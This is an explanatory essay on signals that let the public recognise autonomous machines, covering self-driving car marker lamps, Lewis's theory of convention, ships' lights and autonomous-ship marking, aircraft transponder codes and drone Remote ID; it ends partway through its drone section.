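# How the public can recognize autonomous agents: signalling conventions from ships' lights to AI labels

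## What a shared signal has to do

A recognition signal is a light, sound, word, symbol or data message that tells people what kind of thing they are meeting. Ships carried such signals long before any vessel could steer itself. Lawmakers and engineers now want similar ones for machines that act with little or no human control, such as self-driving cars, drones, chatbots, software that browses the web, and programs that produce voices and pictures. Some of these signals are old and known to nearly everyone who needs them, while others exist only in a standard or statute that few people outside the trade have read. Designing the lamp or label is usually easier than getting the people on both sides of an encounter to expect the same thing of it, so much of the theory comes from philosophy and game theory.

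A pedestrian at a crossing sees a car approach with a person asleep in the driver's seat. If the car has an automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5 on the scale engineers use), which does all of the driving while engaged, the nap may be harmless. If it has only driver assistance (Levels 0 to 2), which the driver must supervise, the person who should be watching the road is asleep. The two kinds of car look the same from the kerb.

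Such encounters happen. Shepardson (2026), in *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers*, reported that NBC News had found 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, adds that drivers in California received 13 citations and that one owner said "the taboo has fallen away" as the software improved. The software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), is still a Level 2 system, as TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) points out, so the person at the wheel is responsible at all times. In October 2026, a 22-year-old told the California Highway Patrol that he had been asleep with the feature on when his car passed flares and cones and hit a parked patrol car in Fairfield. Two officers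 inside suffered serious injuries, according to KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates*.

In *Turquoise lamps on cars that cannot drive themselves*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considers a car with a lit marker lamp, a blue-green exterior lamp meant to show that an automated driving system is engaged. A police officer, pedestrian, cyclist or motorist who sees the lamp and wonders whether the occupant should be paying attention needs a better answer than "maybe no but also maybe yes". The officer needs the answer to decide whether to stop the car, the motorist to decide whether to sound the horn, and the pedestrian to decide whether to step out. A lamp that shows who is driving answers the officer's question and perhaps the motorist's, but only part of the pedestrian's, because the software driving the car may not have detected anyone at the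 crossing. Smith notes that a United Nations road safety forum recommends that systems at Levels 4 and 5 communicate their "status and intention", which are two separate pieces of information.

The signal also has to show whether a human is driving at that moment, since the same car may have a human driver in the morning and none in the afternoon. The convention has to define what an unlit lamp means as well as a lit one.

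### Convention and common knowledge

Nothing about blue-green light suggests software. People can connect the two only if they expect others to make the same connection, and the standard account of how such expectations hold together is the one that the philosopher David Lewis gave in his 1969 book *Convention*. Lewis started from coordination problems: situations in which people do well only if their choices fit together, and in which more than one fitting combination exists. Which side of the road to drive on is the usual example. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out the definition, a regularity R in the behaviour of a population, in some situation that keeps recurring, is a convention when five things are true and the population has common knowledge of them:

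1. All members of the population follow R.
2. Each member expects the others to follow it too.
3. Their preferences among the possible combinations of actions are roughly alike.
4. Everyone wants general conformity to R, provided that all the others, or all but one, conform.
5. Everyone would want general conformity to some rival regularity just as conditionally, where nobody could follow both R and the rival at once.

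The second and fourth conditions make a convention stable. A driver who expects everyone else to keep right has good reason to keep right too, and doing so confirms what the others expected. The fifth condition makes the convention arbitrary, because keeping left would have worked as well. Lewis later loosened the definition to allow exceptions.

Signals fit the same pattern. *David Lewis on Convention*, by Lepore and Stone, works through Lewis's example of the lanterns that a church sexton hung in Boston to warn Paul Revere of a British attack. One lantern for land and two for sea would work, and so would the reverse, as long as both men used the same code. In a version with cars, each car has a blue lamp and an amber lamp. Carmakers choose which lamp to light when software is driving and which when a person is, and pedestrians choose how to read them. Each cell in the payoff table lists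 the carmakers' payoff first and the pedestrians' second.

| | Pedestrians take blue to mean software | Pedestrians take amber to mean software |
|---|---|---|
| Blue for software, amber for a person | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Amber for software, blue for a person | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each matching pair is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. Nothing in the table favours one colour over the other.

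The table leaves out a third stable outcome. Carmakers might fit lamps for decoration, in any colour regardless of who or what is driving, and pedestrians might ignore them. Pedestrians would then learn nothing by starting to watch the lamps, and a carmaker would gain nothing by starting to use them carefully, because nobody would be watching. Game theorists call this pooling. A new recognition signal starts out in roughly this state, however well its designers chose the colour.

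Lewis thought that people first arrive at one solution by chance, by agreement, or because it stands out, and that precedent then entrenches it. When the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would meet a friend in New York on a given day without having arranged it, most chose noon at Grand Central Station. No lamp colour stands out in this way as the sign for software, so an authority usually has to pick one. Lewis's theory allows for this, but a decree creates a convention in his sense only if most people follow it. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objected that a circle of friends can have a convention of sending thank-you notes that few of them still observe. She may be right about how people ordinarily use the word, but Lewis's stricter standard matters more to a pedestrian at a crossing. If carmakers mostly disregard a lamp rule, the pedestrian can infer very little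 from the lamps, even if the rule is legally binding.

The remaining requirement is common knowledge, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) distinguishes from mutual knowledge. A fact is mutual knowledge in a group if each member knows it. It is common knowledge if, in addition, each knows that each knows it, each knows that each knows that, and so on without end. For example, every student in a class may have heard privately that the teacher will be late, and each may think that nobody else has. Once one of them says it aloud to the class, it becomes common knowledge.

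Suppose every pedestrian in a town has privately learned that a blue lamp means software is driving, but the carmakers believe hardly anyone has. The carmakers see little point in keeping the lamps accurate, and pedestrians who suspect this stop relying on them, even though they all know what blue means. A question in the driving test or a loud public campaign can fix this where private leaflets reaching as many people might not, because people who see it also know that others have seen it. Strict common knowledge is a lot to expect of strangers on a street, and people using a real signal probably have no more than a confident shared expectation. Several philosophers have attacked the common-knowledge requirement in Lewis's definition or proposed weaker substitutes.

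Lewis's signalling problems assume that sender and receiver both want the receiver to respond correctly. Two ships on crossing courses come close to meeting that condition. When Lewis extended the theory to language and proposed a convention of truthfulness, critics including Bernard Williams and Wayne Davis doubted that the convention would sustain itself. Almost every driver wants to avoid a collision, but many speakers want someone to believe a falsehood, and other people's honesty gives them no reason to be honest. A fraudster with a cloned voice is in that position, and so, to a lesser degree, is a company that expects customers to stay longer if they think a person is answering. Lepore and Stone observe that when interests diverge, senders may hide information or send unreliable signals, and receivers may discount what they get.

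A convention can survive some conflict of interest if people are penalized for breaking it. The economist Robert Sugden gives the example of two academics who swap houses every summer. Each would find it easier to leave a mess, but tidies up because the other could retaliate next year. A person who encounters a picture or a caller only once has no later chance to retaliate, so a platform, an inspector or a court has to impose the penalty.

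### Kinds of signal

A presence signal shows only that something is there. A pedestrian who hears the artificial sound of an electric car at low speed knows that a vehicle is near, but not who or what is driving it. A status signal, such as the marker lamp or a label on an AI-generated image, shows what kind of thing is there or who controls it at the moment. Status signals are harder to run because, unlike presence signals, they can be false even when the thing is present, as when the lamp stays lit after the human driver has taken over.

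Signals also differ in how much teaching they need. Lepore and Stone distinguish coordination that rests on innate machinery, such as the dance by which honeybees direct each other to nectar, from coordination on whatever option seems natural and from coordination on learned expectations. Only the learned kind is convention in Lewis's sense. Almost anyone would take a hum that grows louder as a sign of an approaching object, but people need to be told what a turquoise lamp means, and Smith thinks it unlikely that the public yet broadly associates the colour with automated driving. A plain sentence such as "I am an AI" falls in between, because it is entirely conventional but relies on a language the listener learned long ago.

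Lewis's definition refers to a population, and how complex a signal can be depends on which population uses it. Ships' officers and pilots study their signals, sit examinations and can lose a licence, so an elaborate code can work among them. Pedestrians include small children, tourists and people who cannot tell green from blue, and they are not tested on signals. A signal for the public can therefore probably carry only one or two meanings.

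Finally, people can see or hear some signals directly but need a device or software to read others. Ships and drones broadcast their identity by radio, and a watermark is a pattern in an image or a recording that software can detect. Machine-readable signals can carry far more information than a lamp can, such as a registration number or an exact position, and people don't have to learn a code to use them. However, equipment makers have to agree on a code, and bystanders without the equipment can't read the signal.

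### How far to trust a signal

Even a signal that everyone understands can mislead, and simple arithmetic shows by how much. Three quantities matter. Let *a* be the share of machines among the things a person meets. Let *c* be coverage, the share of those machines that carry the signal, and *f* false use, the share of everything else that carries it anyway. The machines with the signal then make up *ac* of all the things met, and the impostors make up (1 − *a*)*f*. Dividing the machines with the signal by everything with the signal gives the chance that a thing with the signal is a machine, and the same reasoning gives the chance for a thing without it:

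P(machine | signal) = ac / (ac + (1 − a)f)

P(machine | no signal) = a(1 − c) / (a(1 − c) + (1 − a)(1 − f))

Here are some worked cases. All the inputs are invented.

| Invented case | a | c | f | Chance of a machine, signal present | Chance of a machine, signal absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car lamps | 1% | 100% | 5% | 17% | 0% |
| Car lamps, less false use | 1% | 100% | 0.1% | 91% | 0% |
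| Image labels | 40% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 25% |
| Image labels, higher coverage | 40% | 95% | 0% | 100% | 3% |

Suppose 100 out of 10,000 cars are automated and all of them carry the lamp, but so do 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495 cars. A pedestrian who sees a lamp is then looking at one of 595 cars, and only 100 of those, or 17%, are driving themselves, even though every automated car has complied with the rule. For the lamp to be right about 90% of the time, false use would have to fall to roughly ten cars in the 9,900. Once automated cars made up 20% of traffic, the same 5% rate of false use would leave the lamp right 83% of the time. A signal for something rare is therefore least reliable when it is new, which supports Smith's plea that regulators look out early for turquoise lamps on cars that cannot drive themselves.

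The image labels are never used falsely, so a labelled image is always AI-made, but an unlabelled image may be AI-made too. If 400 of 1,000 images are AI-made and none are labelled, a viewer faces a 40% chance that any given image is AI-made. If makers label half of the AI-made images, 200 of the 800 unlabelled images are AI-made, so the chance for an unlabelled image is still 25%, which is rather little improvement. At 95% coverage, only 20 of the 620 unlabelled images are AI-made, or about 3%.

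A viewer who has learned that unlabelled images are nearly always genuine has good reason to believe each of those 20. As labelling becomes more common, the few people who still evade it deceive viewers more effectively, so the reward for evasion can grow as the scheme succeeds.

Both formulas are instances of Bayes' theorem and are shorter when written as odds. Seeing the signal multiplies the odds that the thing is a machine by *c*/*f*, and not seeing it multiplies them by (1 − *c*)/(1 − *f*). When coverage and false use are equal, both factors are 1 and the signal carries no information, which is the pooling outcome.

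In practice, receivers rarely know *c* or *f*, and the formulas treat whatever they meet as a random draw, which it often isn't. Swindlers, unlike honest makers, do not label their images, so an unlabelled picture from a stranger who wants money deserves more suspicion than the 3% average suggests. The pedestrian at the crossing has a similar problem, because a car with a sleeping occupant is not a random draw from all cars. The right value of *a* is the share of machines among things met in that particular situation, which usually nobody has measured.

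Five questions, then, bear on whether a recognition signal can do its job:

1. Who must learn it: a licensed profession, or everyone who crosses a street or opens a web page?
2. Who must send it, and does that duty fall on the maker of the machine or on whoever is using it?
3. Who checks, and can they observe both missing signals and false ones?
4. Who gains by faking the signal or by hiding it?
5. What can the receiver do with it in the time available, which for a pedestrian may be two seconds?

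## Ships' lights, shapes and radio identity, from the 1840s to autonomous ships

Nearly all seagoing ships follow one code of lights, which grew out of much older steering customs. *Rules Required for Operating Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Miyoshi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2022) traces one of these customs, that the more manoeuvrable ship should keep clear, to the Code of Hammurabi. Sailing ships could manage with such customs because those in the same stretch of water mostly moved with the same wind and tide. Steamers could go in any direction at any hour, and collision rules became vital once they appeared, according to Porathe's 2019 discussion paper, *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) and the COLREGS*.

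### One code for all ships

In 1840 Trinity House, the London corporation that looks after English lighthouses, drew up two rules for steamers. A steamer passing another vessel in a narrow channel had to keep that vessel on its port (left) side, and two steamers on crossing courses had to turn to starboard (right) and pass port side to port side. Parliament combined them into one rule in the Steam Navigation Act of 1846.

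An officer can apply such a rule at night only if he can tell which way the other ship is pointing, and a plain white lantern doesn't show that. An American act of 1838 required steamboats to carry signal lights but didn't specify their colour or position. In 1848 the British Admiralty, using powers under the 1846 Act, ordered steamers to show a white light at the masthead, a green one to starboard and a red one to port. A year later Congress required sailing vessels on the Great Lakes to show red when the wind came from starboard and green when it came from port. A red light on a British steamer meant that her port side was in view, while on a Lake Erie schooner it meant that the wind was from starboard. Either code could work among people who all used it, as Lewis's theory predicts, but an officer who knew only one would misread the lights of a ship that used the other.

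Britain and France agreed on common regulations in 1863, and by 1864 more than 30 countries had adopted them, according to *Autonomous ships and the collision avoidance regulations* (Hannaford, Maes and Van Hassel, 2022). British law applied the regulations to foreign ships in British waters, so foreign owners who traded there needed the lights whether or not their own countries had adopted the rules. Each country that joined gave the rest more reason to follow, because other crews could misread a ship with unusual lights.

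In April 1867 the American sailing ship *Berkshire* was crossing the Atlantic with a white light at her bow and no coloured sidelights. Officers of the British steamer *Scotia* mistook the white light for the masthead light of a distant steamer, and the ships collided. The US Supreme Court held the *Berkshire* at fault in 1871, reasoning that the regulations on ships' lights had become the general law of the sea because so many maritime nations had accepted them.

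A conference in Washington revised the regulations in 1889, and aircraft designers later borrowed their red and green lights. Further revisions followed in 1948 and 1960. The 1960 text added a rule for ships that detect each other by radar alone. It followed several accidents in which officers had relied on radar, the best known of which was the 1956 collision of the *Stockholm* and the *Andrea Doria*. In 1972 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the present International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREG), which took effect in 1977 and now contain 41 rules and four annexes.

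### How to read the lights

A power-driven vessel under way at night shows each of her lights through a fixed arc.

| Light | Colour | Arc | Directions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masthead light | White | 225° | From dead ahead to 22.5° behind the beam on both sides |
| Starboard sidelight | Green | 112.5° | From dead ahead to 22.5° behind the starboard beam |
| Port sidelight | Red | 112.5° | From dead ahead to 22.5° behind the port beam |
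| Sternlight | White | 135° | 67.5° to either side of dead astern |

The beam is the direction at right angles to the keel. The two sidelights together cover the same 225° as the masthead light, and the sternlight covers the remaining 135°, so at least one light is visible from every direction. A ship 50 metres or longer also carries a second masthead light, higher and further back than the first.

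A watchkeeper can use these arcs to work out the other ship's heading and who has to act. If the two masthead lights line up vertically with both red and green showing below, the other ship is approaching head-on, and both ships must turn to starboard. A single white light may be a sternlight, in which case the watchkeeper's own ship is overtaking and must keep clear. It may also be a small vessel at anchor, so the watchkeeper has to see how it moves. Rule 13 defines overtaking as coming up from more than 22.5° behind the other ship's beam, the angle at which its sidelights cut out.

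When two power-driven vessels cross, the one that has the other on her starboard side must give way. She sees the other's port side, which shows a red light. The other ship sees a green light and must hold her course and speed.

In a hypothetical encounter in open water on a clear night, ship A is steaming due north at 12 knots. Six nautical miles away, 45° off her starboard bow, her officer sees two white lights, the lower to the left of the higher. The lower light is the forward one, so ship B is moving from right to left. COLREG requires a large ship's masthead lights to be visible for at least six miles but her sidelights for only three, so the officer may not see B's coloured sidelight until later. When a red light appears under the white ones, it confirms that the officer is seeing B's port side, and B's heading must lie between south-west and north-north-west.

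Six minutes after the first sighting, the distance has shrunk to 4.3 miles and B, heading due west at 12 knots, is still in exactly the same direction. A steady bearing with a falling distance means that the ships are on course to collide, in this case in about 15 minutes. A has B on her starboard side, so she must give way, and Rule 16 requires her to take early and substantial action. Her officer turns 60° to starboard. A will now pass behind B with about two miles to spare, the distance that the Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners, suggests for the open sea.

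As A turns, B's officer sees A's green light disappear and a red one come into view, and so learns of the manoeuvre without any message. If A had done nothing, Rule 17 would have allowed B to act alone once A's failure became apparent, and would have required B to act once A could no longer prevent the collision alone. In fog, ships that cannot see each other no longer have separate roles. Rule 19 gives both the duty to avoid a collision, so neither may simply keep its course and speed.

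All this assumes that both ships can manoeuvre normally. A vessel is "not under command" when an exceptional event, such as an engine failure, leaves it unable to manoeuvre as the rules require. It shows two red lights in a vertical line, or two black balls by day. A vessel whose work restricts its movement, such as a dredger or cable layer, shows red, white and red lights, or a ball, a diamond and a ball by day. Ordinary power-driven vessels must keep clear of both. These are status signals in the full sense, because the crew displays them when the condition begins and removes them when it ends.

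COLREG has also added signals for new kinds of craft. A hovercraft riding on its air cushion shows a flashing yellow light, and in 2001 the IMO adopted a flashing red light for wing-in-ground craft, which fly just above the water.

### Why officers can rely on the lights

Requiring ships to carry lights increases the number that do, and Rule 20 deals with misleading lights. Between sunset and sunrise, ships must not show any other light that could be mistaken for a prescribed one, would make the prescribed lights harder to see or tell apart, or would interfere with a proper look-out. This applies whatever the crew intends, so a green deck lamp that could be mistaken for a starboard sidelight breaks the rule even if the crew only wants to see its nets.

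Hannaford and colleagues note that trainee officers often memorize the code word for word. Candidates for a licence must also show that they can tell the colours apart. Surveyors check the lights on behalf of the country where the ship is registered, and inspectors in foreign ports can detain a ship with serious defects.

After a collision, a court examines what each ship signalled. In *The Pennsylvania* (1873), a sailing ship under way in fog had been ringing a bell, the signal of a ship at anchor. The US Supreme Court ruled that a ship which breaks a rule meant to prevent collisions must prove that her breach could not have caused the accident, which is very hard to do. Marine Link's *Autonomous Cargo Ships and New Collision Regulations* (2022) notes that American courts have continued to treat misused sound signals and unanswered radio calls as grounds for liability.

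Self-interest probably deters false signals more than the courts do. A ship that swapped its sidelights would increase its own risk of collision. Crews are more tempted to misuse the restricted-manoeuvrability signal, because other ships have to keep clear of any ship that shows it.

Even trained mariners make mistakes. Hannaford and colleagues cite a European project with roughly 1,500 participants, which concluded that the rules are not easy to understand or apply, and research in which experienced mariners understood them only 15% better than inexperienced ones. Most of the difficulty seems to lie in judgements that COLREG leaves to "the ordinary practice of seamen", such as what counts as "early".

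### Identity by radio

Lights show a vessel's type and heading, but not its identity. The automatic identification system (AIS) adds this by broadcasting the ship's name, identity number, position, course and speed by radio every few seconds. The ship then appears as a labelled symbol on other ships' radar or chart screens. SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, requires AIS on ships of 300 gross tonnage or more on international voyages and on passenger ships of any size. AIS messages also include a status field with entries such as "not under command", which can repeat what the two red lights show. An officer has to set this field by hand and may forget to change it.

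AIS covers fewer vessels than lights do and is more open to false use. Many small craft are not required to carry it, and crews sometimes switch it off to avoid pirates or to hide illegal fishing or smuggling. In *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (2024), Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues compared satellite images with AIS records and found that 72–76% of the world's industrial fishing vessels were missing from public tracking, as was 21–30% of transport and energy vessel activity. Not all of these gaps break a rule, but they mean that an AIS screen showing no vessels is poor evidence that none are there. COLREG still requires a look-out by sight and hearing.

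AIS broadcasts are also easy to fake, because the system cannot check who sent a message. A crew can type in another ship's identity, jamming or fake satellite signals can corrupt the reported position, and someone ashore can broadcast messages for a ship that doesn't exist. In June 2021, AIS tracks showed a British destroyer and a Dutch frigate approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol while both were in port in Odesa. A sidelight cannot be faked from another country, because there has to be a lamp where the officer sees the light.

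The VHF data exchange system (VDES), the successor to AIS, carries more data at higher speed. In May 2026 the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted rules that will let ships carry it as an alternative to AIS. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the expected starting date and says that VDES will add authentication to reduce the risk of spoofing. Authentication lets a receiver check that a message came from the sender it names and that nobody altered it. That should make it much harder to impersonate a ship or invent one. But it cannot make a silent ship transmit, and an authenticated message will still give the wrong position if the ship's satellite receiver has picked up false signals. Ships that keep AIS will also continue to send unauthenticated messages for years.

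### Whether to mark an autonomous ship

A maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) is one that can operate to some degree without human interaction. Some have a crew on board, and others are empty and controlled by software or a person ashore. Porathe proposed that a ship should identify itself whenever a computer program is navigating, whether or not an officer is standing by. Its AIS symbol could include an "A", and at night it could show an all-round purple light at the masthead. He suggested purple because ships do not use it for anything else.

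Porathe hoped that the mark would make these ships easier to predict. If officers know that autonomous ships always follow COLREG, they can learn what to expect of them, whereas with a crewed ship they have to allow for misunderstandings and violations. But he also gave reasons to doubt that autonomous ships will be that predictable. Their sensors may detect fog differently from a human eye, so that the software follows the rules for clear weather while the officer on the other ship follows Rule 19. A program that tracks traffic over a very long range may also turn the ship hours before a human would see a reason to. Human practice varies too. An officer on a fast ferry between Sweden and Denmark told Porathe that the ferry kept out of the way of everything that moved, whatever COLREG required, because it was so quick and manoeuvrable.

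For one of two surveys of seafarers, Hannaford and colleagues recruited licensed deck officers through professional networks and personal contacts between January and March 2021. Of the 562 people who took part, 271 finished the long questionnaire, and 223 of those were deck officers. For each of 18 questions, they chose between the current text of a rule, an amended text, and saying the two were equally good. The officers preferred the current text in 13 of the 18. The most popular amendment was an extra all-round light for MASS in a colour that COLREG does not yet use. It was chosen by 72.2%, against 21.1% for the current rule. Of the 169 who then answered a question about colour, 59.8% picked purple and 40.2% turquoise, the colour the car industry has proposed for its marker lamps.

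Neither colour clearly satisfies Rule 20. Turquoise is close to the green of a starboard sidelight. Purple light mixes red and blue, and haze scatters blue more than red, so a purple lamp might look red from far away. Both colours would need tests at sea.

Miyoshi and colleagues surveyed 130 people between November 2020 and February 2021: 104 employees of two shipping companies, 20 pilots and six staff of a training agency. When asked how to help identify MASS at sea, 96.2% wanted a signal by AIS or similar means and 68.5% wanted special lights or shapes. The question assumed that MASS should be identifiable, so the answers are better evidence of which kind of mark seafarers prefer than of how many want one. In a separate question, though, 75.4% said they would first need to establish whether a vessel was a MASS. Both surveys collected opinions about ships that few respondents can have encountered,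 and neither tested whether a mark leads officers to steer more safely.

The case against marking autonomous ships is that a ship that obeys COLREG already shows other ships everything they need to know. If its software gives way when a human officer would have to, it makes no difference to them who is steering. Hannaford and colleagues noticed a tension in their own results, in that many officers wrote that MASS should be treated like any other vessel, yet most wanted to be able to tell MASS apart from other ships.

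A mark could also do harm. The same 75.4% in the survey by Miyoshi and colleagues said they would navigate to suit the vessel's characteristics if it was a MASS. Suppose that A in the earlier encounter is autonomous and shows a purple light. B must hold her course, but her officer distrusts the software and turns hard to port just as A makes her correct turn to starboard. The two turns bring the ships back towards each other. Rule 17 warns against this manoeuvre, and the officer might not have tried it if A had been unmarked. Other crews might instead cut across a marked ship because they expect the software to yield.

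Unless autonomous ships behave differently from other ships, the mark adds nothing and may tempt people to depart from the rules. If they do behave differently, officers need to know how, and a purple light can't show that. In the survey by Miyoshi and colleagues, 77.7% wanted to know how MASS navigate in heavy traffic, which may vary with the manufacturer's software. A radio message can carry more detail and raises no problem under Rule 20, so an AIS or VDES entry looks like the better first step. However, it would reach only ships with a receiver, and anyone could fake it on AIS.

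A third option is to use a signal that already exists. Miyoshi and colleagues report that an American advisory body proposed classing unmanned vessels under autonomous control as restricted in their ability to manoeuvre. That would have given them the red, white and red lights and made other power-driven ships keep clear. In the survey, 12.3% of seafarers would put MASS in that class, while 81.5% regarded them as ordinary power-driven vessels.

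### The MASS Code of 2026

The IMO has so far kept to the existing signals. In May 2026 its Maritime Safety Committee adopted the non-mandatory *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, which took effect on 1 July. It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard, and governments may apply it to smaller ones as far as practicable.

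Under Chapter 16 of the Code, a MASS should comply with COLREG, and its navigation system should be able to follow COLREG to prevent collisions. Under Chapter 8, a MASS has no privilege over conventional ships, which is hard to reconcile with the American proposal. Nothing in the Code's 24 chapters, appendix or two annexes calls for a distinctive light, shape, sound or AIS mark.

The Code provides status signals for the people who run the ship. Chapter 18 calls for a clear indication, on board and in the remote operations centre, of where control currently lies. Under Chapter 8, the ship should also be able to notify its crew and remote operators when it enters a fallback state, a planned response for when it can no longer stay within its operating limits. The Code provides no equivalent notice for officers on passing ships, who have to rely on the ordinary COLREG signals, such as the two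 red lights of a vessel not under command.

The IMO's review of how existing treaties would apply to MASS, completed in 2021, ranked COLREG as a high priority and listed lights, shapes and sound signals among the matters to address. It concluded that COLREG would need some amendments for ships with nobody on board but should keep as much of its current content as possible. A 2022 Marine Link article described amending COLREG to add special lights, shapes and sounds, along with a new AIS designation, as the simplest course. The resolutions listed in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), which covers the May meeting, include amendments to SOLAS and several other instruments but none to COLREG.

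The IMO plans to adopt a mandatory version of the Code by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. InterManager's *IMO Sub Committee on Navigation Communications and Search and Rescue* (2026) reports that the committee has assigned six sub-committees, including the one for navigation, to help with the mandatory version. An "experience-building phase" will come first, and the committee was due to consider its framework in December 2026. Governments will submit data on how the Code works in practice, and the IMO will look for where the evidence supports changes. If governments record how crewed ships behave around unmarked MASS, their data could provide the evidence that the two opinion surveys lack.

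## Aircraft lights, transponders and drone identification, 1919 to 2026

The first international convention on air navigation, written in Paris in 1919, took its rules for lights almost entirely from the ships' code. An aeroplane at night had to show a green light on its right, a red one on its left and a white one behind. On a modern aircraft, each coloured light covers 110° from dead ahead and the tail light covers the remaining 140°, within a few degrees of the arcs on a ship. Pilots read the lights much as watchkeepers on ships do, and follow similar rules for turning or giving way when they meet head-on or cross.

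### Why lights were not enough

The two ships in the hypothetical encounter had about 21 minutes between first sighting and collision. Two airliners flying towards each other, each at 480 knots, cover the same six miles in less than 23 seconds. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, tells pilots to allow 12.5 seconds to notice another aircraft, recognize the danger and get their own aircraft to respond, so each crew would have to spot the other more than three miles away. An aircraft on a collision course is also hard to notice, because it keeps the same bearing and so hardly moves across the windscreen.

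Anti-collision lights flash red or white, typically 40 to 100 times a minute, and can be seen from almost any direction. The flashes alert other pilots to the aircraft's presence, and the steady coloured lights then show which way it is heading. A US rule quoted by Rupprecht Law, a law firm, requires pilots to keep anti-collision lights on if the aircraft has them, unless the pilot decides that it is safer to turn them off. In cloud, for example, the reflected flashes can dazzle the crew.

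Neither kind of light works through cloud. On 30 June 1956 two airliners flying around towering clouds collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. In that airspace the crews, not a controller, were responsible for spotting and avoiding other aircraft. The disaster helped persuade Congress to create the FAA two years later, and controllers came to rely on radar and radio identification across much more of the sky.

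Radar on its own shows an echo without a name. During the Second World War, air forces had fitted their aircraft with transponders, radios that answer a radar pulse with a coded reply, to tell friend from foe. The civil version works like this:

1. A rotating antenna on the ground sends pairs of pulses on 1030 MHz. The spacing of the pulses determines whether the transponder returns its identity code or its altitude.
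2. The transponder replies on 1090 MHz with a four-digit code that the controller has assigned to the flight, or with the altitude from the aircraft's pressure sensor.
3. A computer calculates the distance from the delay and the direction from the angle of the antenna, then matches the code to a flight plan.
4. The controller sees a moving label with a call sign and altitude, and can tell one of two converging crews to turn, climb or descend.

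Newer transponders also send a permanent address for each aircraft, so a radar or another aircraft can contact each one individually. Collision-avoidance units on airliners use this to track nearby traffic. If two aircraft get too close, their units coordinate by radio to direct one crew to climb and the other to descend.

On 1 July 2002, the collision-avoidance units on two aircraft over Überlingen, in southern Germany, told one crew to climb and the other to descend. But a controller had already told the first crew to descend. That crew obeyed the controller, the other crew obeyed their unit, and both aircraft descended and collided, killing 71 people. The equipment had worked, but the crews did not share a rule about which instruction took priority. International rules now explicitly require pilots to follow the unit.

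The latest step is ADS-B (automatic dependent surveillance–broadcast). An aircraft with ADS-B Out works out its position by satellite and broadcasts its position, identity, altitude and velocity about twice a second, without waiting for a radar pulse. Controllers, pilots with ADS-B In and anyone on the ground with a cheap receiver can pick up the broadcast, and flight-tracking websites get most of their data this way. The FAA has required ADS-B Out in most controlled airspace since January 2020. Like AIS on ships, ADS-B has no authentication.

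ADS-B messages include a field for the type of aircraft, and one of its values means "unmanned". Aviation therefore already has a standard way to mark unmanned craft, something the designers of autonomous ships are still debating. But US rules bar small drones from transmitting ADS-B without special permission, because large numbers of them could crowd the frequencies that airliners use.

### Four digits for an emergency

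A transponder code has four digits, each from 0 to 7, which gives 4,096 possible codes. Controllers assign most of them flight by flight, only to identify the aircraft, but a few have a fixed meaning.

| Code | What it means | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| 7500 | Hijacking | Asks the crew to confirm the code, then alerts the security authorities |
| 7600 | Radio failure | Expects the crew to follow the published procedure for lost contact and keeps other traffic clear |
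| 7700 | Emergency | Gives the aircraft priority and alerts rescue services if necessary |
| 7400 (US) | An unmanned aircraft has lost its control link | Expects the aircraft to follow its pre-programmed route |

The numbers are arbitrary in Lewis's sense, and the people who need them learn them in training. A crew can send one without speaking, which matters in a hijacking or when the radio has failed. The code sets off an alarm on the controller's screen, so controllers don't have to watch for the digits.

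Most false emergency codes are sent by accident. The FAA advises pilots changing from code 2700 to 7200 to go through 2200, because going through 7700 would set off an emergency alarm. In November 2019, an Air Europa crew at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport triggered the hijack alert by mistake, and armed police sealed off part of the terminal. False alarms of this size are expensive but rare, and the authorities know which aircraft sent them, so they can keep treating the code as real.

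Transponder code 7400 is aviation's closest equivalent to a lamp that shows whether a person or software is driving a vehicle. It signals to air traffic controllers that the remote pilot no longer has control and that software is flying the aircraft along a preset route. But only controllers receive the code, and most small drones have no transponder to send it.

### Remote ID, a number plate by radio

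A person who sees a drone hovering over a garden usually wants to know whose it is, but has no radar or training. Regulators addressed this with Remote ID, a system in which the drone broadcasts its identity and position by radio and an ordinary phone can pick up the message.

The FAA at first wanted drones to send this information both by direct broadcast and over a network such as the mobile internet. It dropped the network requirement in its final rule of January 2021, after admitting that it had not foreseen many of the difficulties, according to GAO's *Drones* (2024), a review by the US Congress's audit agency. A broadcast reaches only people near the drone, while a network would have let anyone with an internet connection look up the information. Operators can comply by flying a drone with Remote ID built in, attaching a separate module, or staying within an area the FAA has set aside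 for drones without it.

In the EU, Remote ID is mainly a product requirement. The consolidated text of Regulation 2019/945 (EUR-Lex, 2025) requires it on drones of class C1, which are mostly under 900 grams, and on several other classes. Toys and other small drones in class C0, which weigh under 250 grams, do not need it. The US ties Remote ID to registration, which is not required for drones of up to 250 grams flown only for recreation.

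| | United States | European Union (class C1) |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Drone's serial number | Operator's registration number and drone's serial number |
| Position of the drone | Latitude, longitude and altitude | Position, and height above the ground or take-off point |
| Movement | Velocity | Course and ground speed |
| Position of the person | Control station if built in; take-off point if a module | Remote pilot or, if not available, take-off point |
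| Other data | Time; emergency status if built in | Time and emergency status |
| Method | Wi-Fi or Bluetooth broadcast | Broadcast in an open protocol that existing mobile devices can receive |
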